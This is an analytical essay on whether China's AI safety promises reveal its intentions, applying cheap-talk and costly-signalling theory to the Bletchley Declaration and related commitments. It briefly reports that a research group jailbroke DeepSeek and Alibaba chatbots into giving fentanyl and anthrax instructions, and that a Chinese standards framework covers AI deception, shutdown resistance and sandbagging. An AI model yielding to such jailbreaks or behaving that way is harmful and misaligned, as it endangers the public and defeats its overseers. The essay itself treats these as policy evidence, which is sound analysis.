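# China's AI safety commitments as evidence of its intentions

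## What has China promised on AI safety, and what is the dispute about?

Since 2023 the Chinese government has issued or joined several public commitments on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and Chinese companies and research institutions have added their own. They include a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in England, an understanding with the United States about nuclear weapons, a set of company pledges, and an agreement in September 2026 to open a direct line to Washington for warnings about serious AI incidents. Analysts disagree about what these commitments show about China's intentions. Some see them as signs that China's leaders worry about advanced AI and would accept limits on it. Others see them as empty words, or as a way to serve China's standing and its exports. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether one of these items, China's counterpart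 to a safety institute, is a serious national commitment or "mostly talk".

The race narrative, which runs through much of American AI policy, is the claim that the US and China are competing to build the most powerful AI first and that China will not hold back for safety. China's safety promises bear on the second part of that claim, which concerns China's intentions. Much of the argument for American speed depends on that part. If China will press on regardless, an American slowdown would just hand it the lead, but if China would accept limits, the two countries might slow down together.

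President Trump has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China, according to Berkowitz's (2026) report on the direct line agreement, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Ahead of the September talks, Asia Times (2026) described Chinese state media and commentators who also spoke of a race, saying that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

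### Eight commitments

| Date | Commitment | Who made it | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative: principles for all countries | State (Xi Jinping, Foreign Ministry) | No; a proposal to other governments |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: AI should be safe, and countries should cooperate on its risks | State, with the US and others | No; a joint declaration |
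| November 2024 | Lima statement: humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | State (Xi, with President Biden) | No; a political understanding, not a treaty |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments: safety teams, model testing, transparency | 17 companies, through an industry alliance | No; voluntary self-regulation |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA): a network for safety research and exchange | State-backed institutions and scholars | No; it has no regulatory powers |
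| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan: a call for a shared safety framework | State (Foreign Ministry) | No; a proposal to other governments |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai: keep AI under human control | State (Xi) | No; its specific pledges concern aid and training |
| September 2026 | US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | State (Xi, with Trump) | Politically only; no public operating terms |

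None of the eight is a treaty or a law, and breaking one carries no legal penalty. The binding rules on AI developers in China are domestic. Under measures of July 2023, anyone who offers the public a chatbot or image generator must register it with the government, and by the end of 2024 there were 302 registered systems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024 by a Chinese safety research firm, likens the process to a licensing regime. The process tests for problems with content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so it is evidence that the state can restrain AI companies when it wants to, but much weaker evidence that it wants to restrain the most capable models.

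Some entries in the table's third column are not clear-cut. The state signed at Bletchley, but its delegation consisted of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. The company pledges were also closely tied to the state, because the alliance that released them belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. Their text closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers elsewhere had made at a summit in Seoul that May, where Zhipu AI was the Chinese signatory. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) Other Chinese firms had been slow to join, though not necessarily from lack of interest. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the creators of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese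 companies before the summit. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the alliance's pledges as an encouragement to self-regulation.

CnAISDA is even harder to classify. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network with well-known scientists among its leaders, whereas the British and American institutes began as government bodies.

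The commitments in Xi's 2026 speech range from a call for safety measures to specific pledges of help for other countries. Speaking at WAIC for the first time, as DW noted, he called for measures against loss of control (失控), a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The text of the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), also promises developing countries 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes over five years, AI application centres with six regional organisations, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. An observer could check whether China kept each of these promises, but the speech provides no way to check whether it has held back a dangerous model.

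The two governments published different names for their September 2026 agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said that both sides had agreed to the term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list, includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" as the seventh of eight items and does not mention superintelligence. Both versions include a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

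### Who speaks for China

"China says" can mean a speech by Xi, a technical standard or a professor's interview, and these differ enormously in authority.

Xi and the Politburo are the Communist Party's senior leadership, and the Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee holds most of the power. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of those seven, warned at Davos in January 2025 against reckless competition between countries over AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the leaders' priorities into plans and targets. It wrote the national AI development plan of 2017, and more recently set a goal of 70 percent AI penetration of society and the economy within two years. Any account of Chinese intentions has to be consistent with that target as well as the speeches.

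The Foreign Ministry handles China's AI diplomacy. It can propose international rules, but it does not regulate Chinese AI companies. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for partners in China's overseas investment programme. The ministry explained the initiative's purpose the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In the text of the initiative, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the ministry asks all countries to put equal emphasis on development and security. Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that a ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, briefed reporters when China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to start talking about AI.

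That job falls mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the chief regulator of public AI services. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works alongside it and writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. A leader's speech can still influence the work of these bodies. In November 2023, weeks after Xi announced the initiative, the CAC official Gao Lin proposed that it serve as a guiding framework for new standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. So a text that binds no foreign government may still work as an instruction to Chinese officials, and labeling all eight commitments "non-binding" obscures that.

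The army is separate from all of these bodies and answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The civilian ministries have no authority over it, and none of the eight commitments came from it. Xinhua's September list mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, but outside the numbered items and separate from the AI dialogue.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. The official Chinese account, by Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), does not mention this agreement.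 In it, Xi calls on both countries to communicate and coordinate, guard against AI safety risks, and keep AI under human control at all times. The word for safety there is *anquan* (安全), which also means security, including political security. Official accounts of summits are selective, so the omission does not prove Bessent wrong, but so far the evidence for the military pledge is an American official's description of what Xi accepted.

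State-backed laboratories and think tanks, such as CAICT, carry less authority than the state itself, and individual scholars carry less still. Government-backed institutes run safety tests and publish benchmarks, which gives some indication of where public money goes. Individual scholars often go much further than any official. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and has signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The Chinese government has not endorsed such a pause, and Yi's warnings are not state policy, even though he works at a state institution and helps to lead CnAISDA. Scholars sometimes criticise the official position, too. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, argued that China had set out no clear public agenda for the renewed dialogue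 and had left the United States to shape much of it.

### Two readings of the same record

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has collected the hopeful evidence in a short memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which it updated on 13 October. MIRI argues that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Its case rests on how many people have spoken and how senior they are. Xi, the premier, a vice premier and the ambassador to the UN have all asked for international rules or warned about control, over several years and before different audiences. The October version adds perhaps the most interesting evidence, a passage from the framework that TC260 published in September 2026. TC260 described AI systems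 that improve themselves at an accelerating pace and asked whether that progress might outrun human control. It also covered deception, resistance to shutdown, and "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Western safety researchers have the same worries, and here they appear in a document from the body that writes China's standards. On this reading, there is someone in Beijing to negotiate with, and the race narrative is wrong about China's position. The Shenzhen meeting is consistent with this reading. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control.

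Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, reached the opposite conclusion late in 2025, predicting "China first, not safety first". Colville starts with what the leadership tells its own officials. The 2017 plan put China's international standing first among the benefits of AI, and in 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in the global technology contest. Colville sees international governance as a means to the same end. The best evidence Colville offers is an official expert commentary on an earlier version of the safety framework. It says one purpose of the framework was to "gain international trust" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. Colville's group also got chatbots from DeepSeek and Alibaba to give instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years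 before. OpenAI closed the group's accounts after a single such attempt. Colville grants that some Chinese scientists sincerely want safe AI, but sees no reason to assume that the government shares their priorities or that they could change its course.

MIRI's list mixes official positions with personal views. Of the thirteen entries in the October version, eight cover the state or its standards body, and four cover individual scholars, with Yi Zeng appearing in three of those four. The remaining entry, on CnAISDA, combines material from the association's website with its leaders' personal fears. Without the personal statements, the list would still be respectable, but its tone would change, because only the scholars talk about extinction and "existential risks", while the officials speak of control, rules and emergency response.

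The memo also presents Xi generously. In the version MIRI first published in July, the entry on the WAIC speech describes him as warning that AI could escape human control. The October version removes that description and only quotes him, which is fairer, because Xi asked for measures to "forestall loss of control" without discussing how likely it was. Both versions omit the sentence after Xi's call for human control, in which he objects to "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". That complaint about foreign restrictions on China is in the same paragraph as the safety language. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* includes another interpretation, from a conference participant who took the speech as a signal to developing countries that China can be a reliable partner.

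Colville's evidence also has gaps. The chatbot tests measured how well two companies guard against misuse, and companies can be careless even when their government is worried. However, a government that already screens chatbots for political content could presumably screen them for instructions for making anthrax if it cared as much about that. The remark about international trust shows one motive but doesn't rule out others, since a government can want both safe models and foreign customers for them. The essay also predates Xi's WAIC speech, the incident channel and the 2026 framework, which are some of the strongest evidence for MIRI's side.

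The two accounts disagree most directly about open-weight models, which developers cannot recall because anyone can download the trained parameters. Chinese companies release many of their best models this way, and the government treats openness as part of its technology strategy. Colville argues that any real fix for misuse would make the models less accessible, and that Xi's promise of deeper open-source cooperation makes a reversal "an impossibility". That is too strong, because governments do drop strategies. But MIRI's memo lists no case of China giving up something it wants for the sake of safety, and open release is an obvious place to look for one.

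## When does a promise reveal intent?

A single case of China giving something up for safety would be stronger evidence of its intentions than another declaration. A government can sign a statement about AI safety without giving anything up, whether or not it intends to restrain its AI developers, so the signature alone doesn't reveal its intent. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in relation to threats of war, and much of what they found also applies to promises about AI.

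### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or going back on, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. Such statements can still be credible. When a passenger tells a taxi driver the address, that is cheap talk, but the driver believes it because the passenger would gain nothing by lying.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication when the speaker might gain something. A sender knows a fact that a receiver does not and makes a statement about it. The receiver then acts, and the action affects them both. The sender is free to lie, and the receiver knows that. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will then give only a rough report, dividing the range of possible facts into intervals and revealing only which interval contains the truth.

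A numerical example of a standard version of the model shows why. Suppose that China's willingness to limit AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, that only Beijing knows where, and that every value seems equally likely to Washington. Washington wants to match its own restraint to China's willingness, but Beijing always wants the US to show 0.1 more restraint than that. If Washington believed every number it heard, Beijing would add 0.1 to the truth, so exact reports can't stay credible. Beijing can still be credible if it uses only two words, "unwilling" for anything below 0.3 and "willing" for anything above it. Washington answers each word with the average of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the true value is exactly 0.3, Beijing wants American restraint of 0.4, which is halfway between those two answers, so either word suits it. Below 0.3 it does better by saying "unwilling", and above 0.3 by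 saying "willing". Beijing therefore has no reason to lie, and Washington learns something true but imprecise.

If Beijing wants an extra 0.2, the dividing line falls to 0.1, and "willing" covers nine-tenths of the range. At 0.25 the line reaches zero. Beijing would then say "willing" whatever the truth was, and Washington would ignore it, which game theorists call babbling. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains that talk can reveal everything when interests coincide and reveals nothing useful when they are directly opposed. Thomas Schelling noticed that contrast in 1960, and Crawford and Sobel later analyzed the cases in between.

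The US and China share some interests in AI and compete over others, so how believable their statements are depends on the subject. Neither government wants an AI system that nobody can shut down. If one of them warned the other about such a system, it would have little reason to lie, and the other would have good reason to listen. But each country would gain if only the other slowed its AI development, so Beijing has a motive to sound willing to slow down, whatever it plans to do.

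A statement can also reveal intent when making it risks damaging a valuable relationship. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) discusses a case from 1876, when the Russian tsar hoped that Germany would stay neutral if Russia attacked Austria. Bismarck, the German chancellor, refused to guarantee it, and according to a Russian diplomat, this led Russia to give up the idea of war with Austria. Bismarck hadn't spent any money or moved any troops, but he had risked the friendship of a powerful neighbour, which a bluffer would have been less willing to do. China's AI safety statements mostly carry no such risk, because calling for human control of AI annoys nobody whose goodwill Beijing needs.

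### Costly signals

A costly signal is a statement or act that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere party would find it too burdensome to make. If sincere and insincere governments would both accept the burden, making the statement or act shows only that a government could bear it.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands, for example by committing publicly so that their own people will punish them if they back down. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front that they can't recover. The usual example is mobilising troops, though it isn't a pure case because it also makes victory more likely.

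Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two types differ in two ways: when the sender pays, and whether the payment depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four types, and Quek called the two missing ones installment costs and reducible costs. Running a nuclear base in an ally's territory is an installment cost, since the sender pays for it every year whether or not a crisis comes. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost. A government that builds them recovers some of what it spent only if it goes to war, so building them makes its threat of war more believable.

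Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Mechanism | When does the sender pay? | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
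| Sunk costs | Up front | No | Licensing and registration of algorithms, large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Up front | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret, work on standards |

This list is a good guide to where to look for intent, but a government can do several things on it without revealing much. Most of China's eight commitments are policy statements or joint declarations, which tie China's hands only if someone would penalize it for breaking them. China's registration system for chatbots would count as a sunk cost, but the Party had its own reasons to create it. CSET warned that signals can be noisy, that officials can misread them without the right context, and that companies'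 interests may differ from those of their home countries. A Chinese company's pledge may therefore be a signal from the company rather than from Beijing.

Quek also tested how people respond to the four mechanisms, in online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a piece of territory. Quek varied the type of cost attached to the threat and its size (0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale), then asked whether X would follow through. For three of the mechanisms, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, and only a cost of 10 helped. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. The participants were ordinary Americans judging threats by imaginary countries, so the exact pattern may not hold for diplomats judging promises about AI. The experiments also measured what people believe, which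 isn't always what they should believe. Still, the results suggest that token gestures, like a small new institute, won't persuade many people.

Some behaviour is informative even though nobody meant it as a message, as the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in 1970. According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated signals, which a state can send "on the cheap", from indices, which are behaviour that would take too many resources to fake or is too central to how the state works. For AI, the indices would include what China's laboratories build, how they use their chips, and which models they release. Indices are often ambiguous, however. A laboratory that releases a model late may be cautious, or it may just be short of chips.

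Most of this work deals with threats, where the sender wants to look tough, whereas a country that promises restraint wants to look harmless. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that rivals can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The standard example is Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. A Soviet leader who planned to exploit American trust would have been very unlikely to start by giving up eastern Europe. A reassuring gesture has to be large enough to be convincing but not so large that a well-meaning state can't risk it. "Offensive realists", a school of international relations scholars, doubt that this is possible because they think states have to assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020) noted that there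 had been little empirical work on which side is right.

Advanced AI may make reassurance harder still. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It concludes that sunk costs would work badly, because a country on its way to overwhelming power wants to avoid a preventive attack whether its intentions are good or bad. A country with bad intentions has even more to gain from being left alone, so it will accept any sunk cost that a peaceful country would. The paper also notes that intentions can change, because new leaders take over and because power changes leaders.

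The same reasoning applies to China, but most strongly if Beijing expects AI to bring overwhelming power. A Chinese government that saw AI mainly as a way to raise productivity would have much less reason to make sacrifices to disguise its intentions.

### Can Beijing tie its own hands?

A leader who ties their hands needs an audience that will punish them for backing down. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. For a long time, most scholars assumed that democracies could make more believable threats because their leaders, such as American presidents, have to face voters.

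In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that many autocracies, like democracies, can make their threats credible. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen 2018) summarises the conditions in her argument: people at home must be able to punish the leader, they must dislike backing down, and outsiders must be able to see this. In a single-party state, those people can be senior party officials. Weeks estimated that other states had a 27 percent probability of resisting threats from either single-party regimes or democracies, compared with 48 percent for threats from personalist regimes, where the leader controls the security services and hands out the jobs.

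Weeks's data end in 1999. Since then, Xi has abolished the two-term limit on the presidency and concentrated power in his own hands. Whether or not China is now a personalist regime, it has certainly moved in that direction. Fewer officials can now punish Xi for breaking a promise, so his promises are probably less binding than his predecessors' were.

Another possible audience is the public. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) examines how Beijing handled anti-American protests in two crises. It allowed them after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and stifled them after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Protests are dangerous for an authoritarian government and hard to put down, so allowing them showed the Americans that Beijing would find it hard to compromise. This can signal toughness,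 but it doesn't help China signal restraint on AI, because no crowds in Beijing are demanding that it hold back its models.

Li and Chen's surveys of 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015 are closer to the case of an AI promise. In one experiment, some people read that China had promised peacekeepers for a United Nations mission and never sent them, while others read that it had stayed out from the start. The broken promise raised disapproval by about 7 percentage points. Sending the troops and then pulling them out early raised it by 10 points. At the end of the surveys, 78 percent said that a country's reputation is very important and that countries must keep their word. So Chinese people seem to care whether their government keeps its promises to foreigners, or at least the young, urban and educated people in these online samples do. In the experiments on threats, however, Party members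 punished backing down less than other people did, by about 6 points compared with 11, which doesn't fit well with the theory that party insiders hold the leader to account.

These experiments differ greatly from a real AI promise. Li and Chen told people that China had broken its word. If a Chinese laboratory quietly broke a safety promise, censors could keep the news from most of the public, and foreigners might not find out either. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) identifies a free press as an important determinant of audience costs. Vague wording also protects a government. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague, empty threats (bluster). If promises work the same way, Xi would lose little support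 at home by abandoning a general call for human control of AI. People may also forgive a broken promise that helps their own country. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the US gained by it, and there is no obvious reason why Chinese citizens would be stricter.

### Three possible intents

China's AI safety promises could reflect at least three intents. China may be willing to accept limits on AI. It may be worried about AI but unwilling to slow down. Or it may use safety talk mainly for other gains, such as standing among developing countries, customers for its models, or looser American export controls. Calling China "sincere" or "insincere" hides these differences, which matter a great deal for the race narrative.

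China could sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still refuse to slow down. It could sign declarations, fund safety research and write emergency plans in good faith while its laboratories build the most capable models they can. So even proof that a Chinese statement of concern was honest wouldn't show whether China would accept limits. Such statements help little in answering that question, because China would say nearly the same things whether or not it was willing to accept them.

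Sacrifices can reveal intent, but the kind of sacrifice matters. Spending on safety research helps to distinguish real worry from talk that serves other gains, since a government interested only in its image would spend as little as it could. But it doesn't show whether China would accept limits, and the race narrative depends mostly on that. To show it, China would have to give up some speed, sales or secrecy, perhaps by holding back a strong model or letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

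### An illustrative example

The numbers here are invented, and serve only to show how much different kinds of evidence can count. Call a state sincere if it is willing to accept limits, and insincere otherwise. An observer starts out thinking that the chance of sincerity is 50 percent. Suppose that 90 percent of sincere states would make a certain promise, and so would 80 percent of insincere ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

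0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

The promise raises the observer's confidence that the state is sincere from 50 to 53 percent. By the same formula, an act that 60 percent of sincere states would perform, but only 10 percent of insincere ones, would raise it from 50 to 86 percent.

| What the observer sees | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Estimate of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
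| One promise | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Five independent promises | 59% | 33% | 64% |
| The costly act | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| A refusal to promise | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| No costly act, despite the chance | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Five independent promises but no costly act | 24% | 29% | 44% |

It would take sixteen independent promises to match the one act, and real promises are rarely independent. When Xi adopts a phrase, ministries, diplomats and state media repeat it, so five documents containing the same line may provide little more evidence than one. If the later ones only repeat the first, the estimate stays at 53 percent. This weakens any argument that counts how many Chinese officials have spoken about AI safety.

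An observer would learn more from a refusal than from a promise, because nearly everyone promises. In the last row, a state that makes five promises and then passes up the costly act ends up below its starting point of 50 percent. That holds only if the state had a real opportunity to act, and an observer can easily mistake a lack of opportunity for a lack of will.

The result also depends on the assumption that 80 percent of insincere states would make the promise. If the promise were demanding enough that only 40 percent of them would make it, while 90 percent of sincere states still would, it would raise the estimated probability of sincerity to 69 percent. A promise can therefore be good evidence of sincerity if an insincere government would rather not make it.

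### Can cheap statements still matter?

Besides providing evidence of intent, promises can affect what governments do later. A declaration can establish a norm that later governments find awkward to break. It can also help advocates inside the country. Chinese scientists who want stricter testing can cite Xi's own words, much as Gao Lin of the CAC invoked Xi's initiative when proposing new standards. Patell and Guest make a similar case for diplomacy. They class private assurances as cheap talk, but argue that such assurances provide evidence that is "not valueless", and that regular contact builds channels for negotiating stronger commitments.

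The objection is right that promises can have effects, and this is a good reason for other governments to keep asking for them, but it doesn't make a promise better evidence of what China intended when it made it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars had often confused commitment, which changes what a state will do, with signalling, which reveals what it already wanted. A norm can grow out of a declaration that every signatory made cynically. If it does, observers can count the resulting rules, budgets and cancelled projects when they appear, whereas counting them on the day of the signature would assume that they will follow.

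Signing a declaration is some evidence of a government's intent if the government expects the declaration to strengthen its critics at home, because signing is then a risk. In China that risk is probably small, because the Party decides who may cite its words and for what purpose.

### Five tests

An observer can apply this to each of China's commitments by asking the following questions. A commitment that does well on the fourth is stronger evidence of intent than one that does well on both the second and third.

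1. What did it cost? The commitment should have required China to give up something that it would otherwise have kept, and that a China unwilling to accept limits would have refused to give up. Spending that also serves censorship, exports or prestige counts for less.

2. How specific is it? It should be possible to name an act that would break the promise. "AI should remain under human control" rules out almost nothing that a laboratory might do next year. A promise not to release models above a stated level of danger would rule out a good deal.

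3. Can outsiders verify it? Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum: at one end the speaker can lie freely, and at the other can only stay silent. Promises about AI tend to fall near the first end. Patell and Guest point out that a country would have to show not only that its known systems are safe but also that it has no secret ones, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power.

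4. Did China keep the promise when it was inconvenient? Keeping a promise that asks for nothing is easy. The revealing moments come when a rival releases a better model, when relations with Washington break down, or when a Chinese company stands to lose money.

5. Does China say the same thing at home as abroad? A speech to foreign diplomats doesn't change what Chinese laboratories do. An instruction to Chinese officials might, because their careers depend on following it, and a government that wanted its laboratories to go faster would be foolish to tell them to slow down just to impress foreigners.

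## What does China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration show?

On 1 November 2023, China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit that Britain hosted. In its strongest sentence, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) says the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about "unintended issues of control", meaning systems that don't do what people intend.

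The promises are much weaker than the warning. The signatories resolved to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ with "national circumstances". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times. The declaration doesn't limit what anyone may build or give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory. It sets no deadlines, though the signatories hoped to meet again in 2024. They said developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" to make their systems safe, but no government promised to require testing.

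### The argument over inviting China

Britain's decision to invite China to the Bletchley summit drew criticism from many people, including members of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's own party, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* reported that Truss, his predecessor, wrote to him that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged the invitation politically difficult but correct.

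China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, to the summit. At the opening session, Wu shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China two weeks earlier. Wu offered more dialogue on AI safety. He also said that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and called for AI technology to be publicly available on "open source terms", as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters.

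Both phrases come almost word for word from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced on 18 October. The Initiative calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and proposes a testing system based on levels of risk. It also supports discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. But much of the Initiative is about access to the technology. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which is a fairly plain reference to the American chip controls.

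The Chinese delegation used the summit to promote the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xinhua's English-language report, *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023), covers the Initiative and the needs of developing countries at some length but does not mention the declaration China had just signed. Ten days after the signing, the Chinese ambassador presented the Initiative to British readers in The Times, according to *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023).

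### Applying the five tests

Signing required almost no sacrifice from China, which gave up no model, money or secrecy and gained a place beside the United States and an audience for its own proposals. It did compromise on wording. The Initiative mentions "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" but nothing catastrophic, so at Bletchley China signed a darker description of AI than the one it had published two weeks before. The declaration also leaves out open-source release and the complaint about supply chains, both of which Wu's government wanted. A government that cared only about advertising its Initiative might have insisted on including them.

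The declaration is not specific either. It is hard to name an act by a Chinese laboratory that would break it, so Truss's prediction that China would not abide by it is hard to test. Outsiders can verify only the diplomatic parts, such as whether Chinese officials attend later summits and whether Chinese scientists join the promised research network. The Initiative seems to matter more for consistency at home, because a CAC official proposed it, rather than the declaration, as a framework for Chinese standards.

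Every country represented at the summit signed the declaration, including several with no frontier AI developers to restrain. If willing and unwilling governments are equally certain to sign, then by Bayes' rule a signature should not change an observer's estimate of China's willingness. Attending may have been slightly more informative than signing, because China could have stayed away, especially so soon after the new chip rules. But China also had a reason to attend whatever its intentions, since staying away would have left others to discuss the rules without it.

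The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the outcome as "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, said that taking part in safety discussions might reflect real concern among Chinese officials, but at the very least could give China time to work on its own AI. He also thought China might push for strict international rules to slow the Americans if its leaders concluded that the chip controls had made it impossible to keep up. China would then be willing to accept limits only while it was behind.

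Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted China's signature, along with a joint statement with France and plans for a dialogue with the United States, as a sign that the major powers' views on AI safety were converging. Robert Trager of Oxford told Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while their relations were bad. That is a good argument that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't show that China wants to cooperate, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty contained obligations that the Bletchley Declaration lacks.

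The best evidence that China followed through is its role in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has a chapter on loss of control. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated experts to its advisory panel. Two Tsinghua University scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. So more than two years after Bletchley, China was still helping to build the shared scientific understanding it had promised.

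But taking part also required little of China. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report recommends no particular policy and does not necessarily represent any government's views. Nominating an expert also gives a government an early look at the drafts and some influence over them, which even a government unwilling to act on AI safety would want. The advisers and writers took part as individuals, so their work is better evidence of Chinese scientists' views than of the Chinese government's intentions.

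### Signing and declining at four summits

Bletchley was the first of four summits in the same series, and China did not sign everything.

| Summit | What the main governmental text covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic risk, cooperation, research | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Risk thresholds, outside evaluation of frontier models | Took part, did not sign | Signed |
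| Paris, February 2025 | Mainly development, with safety as a condition | Signed | Declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, growth and voluntary schemes | Signed | Signed |

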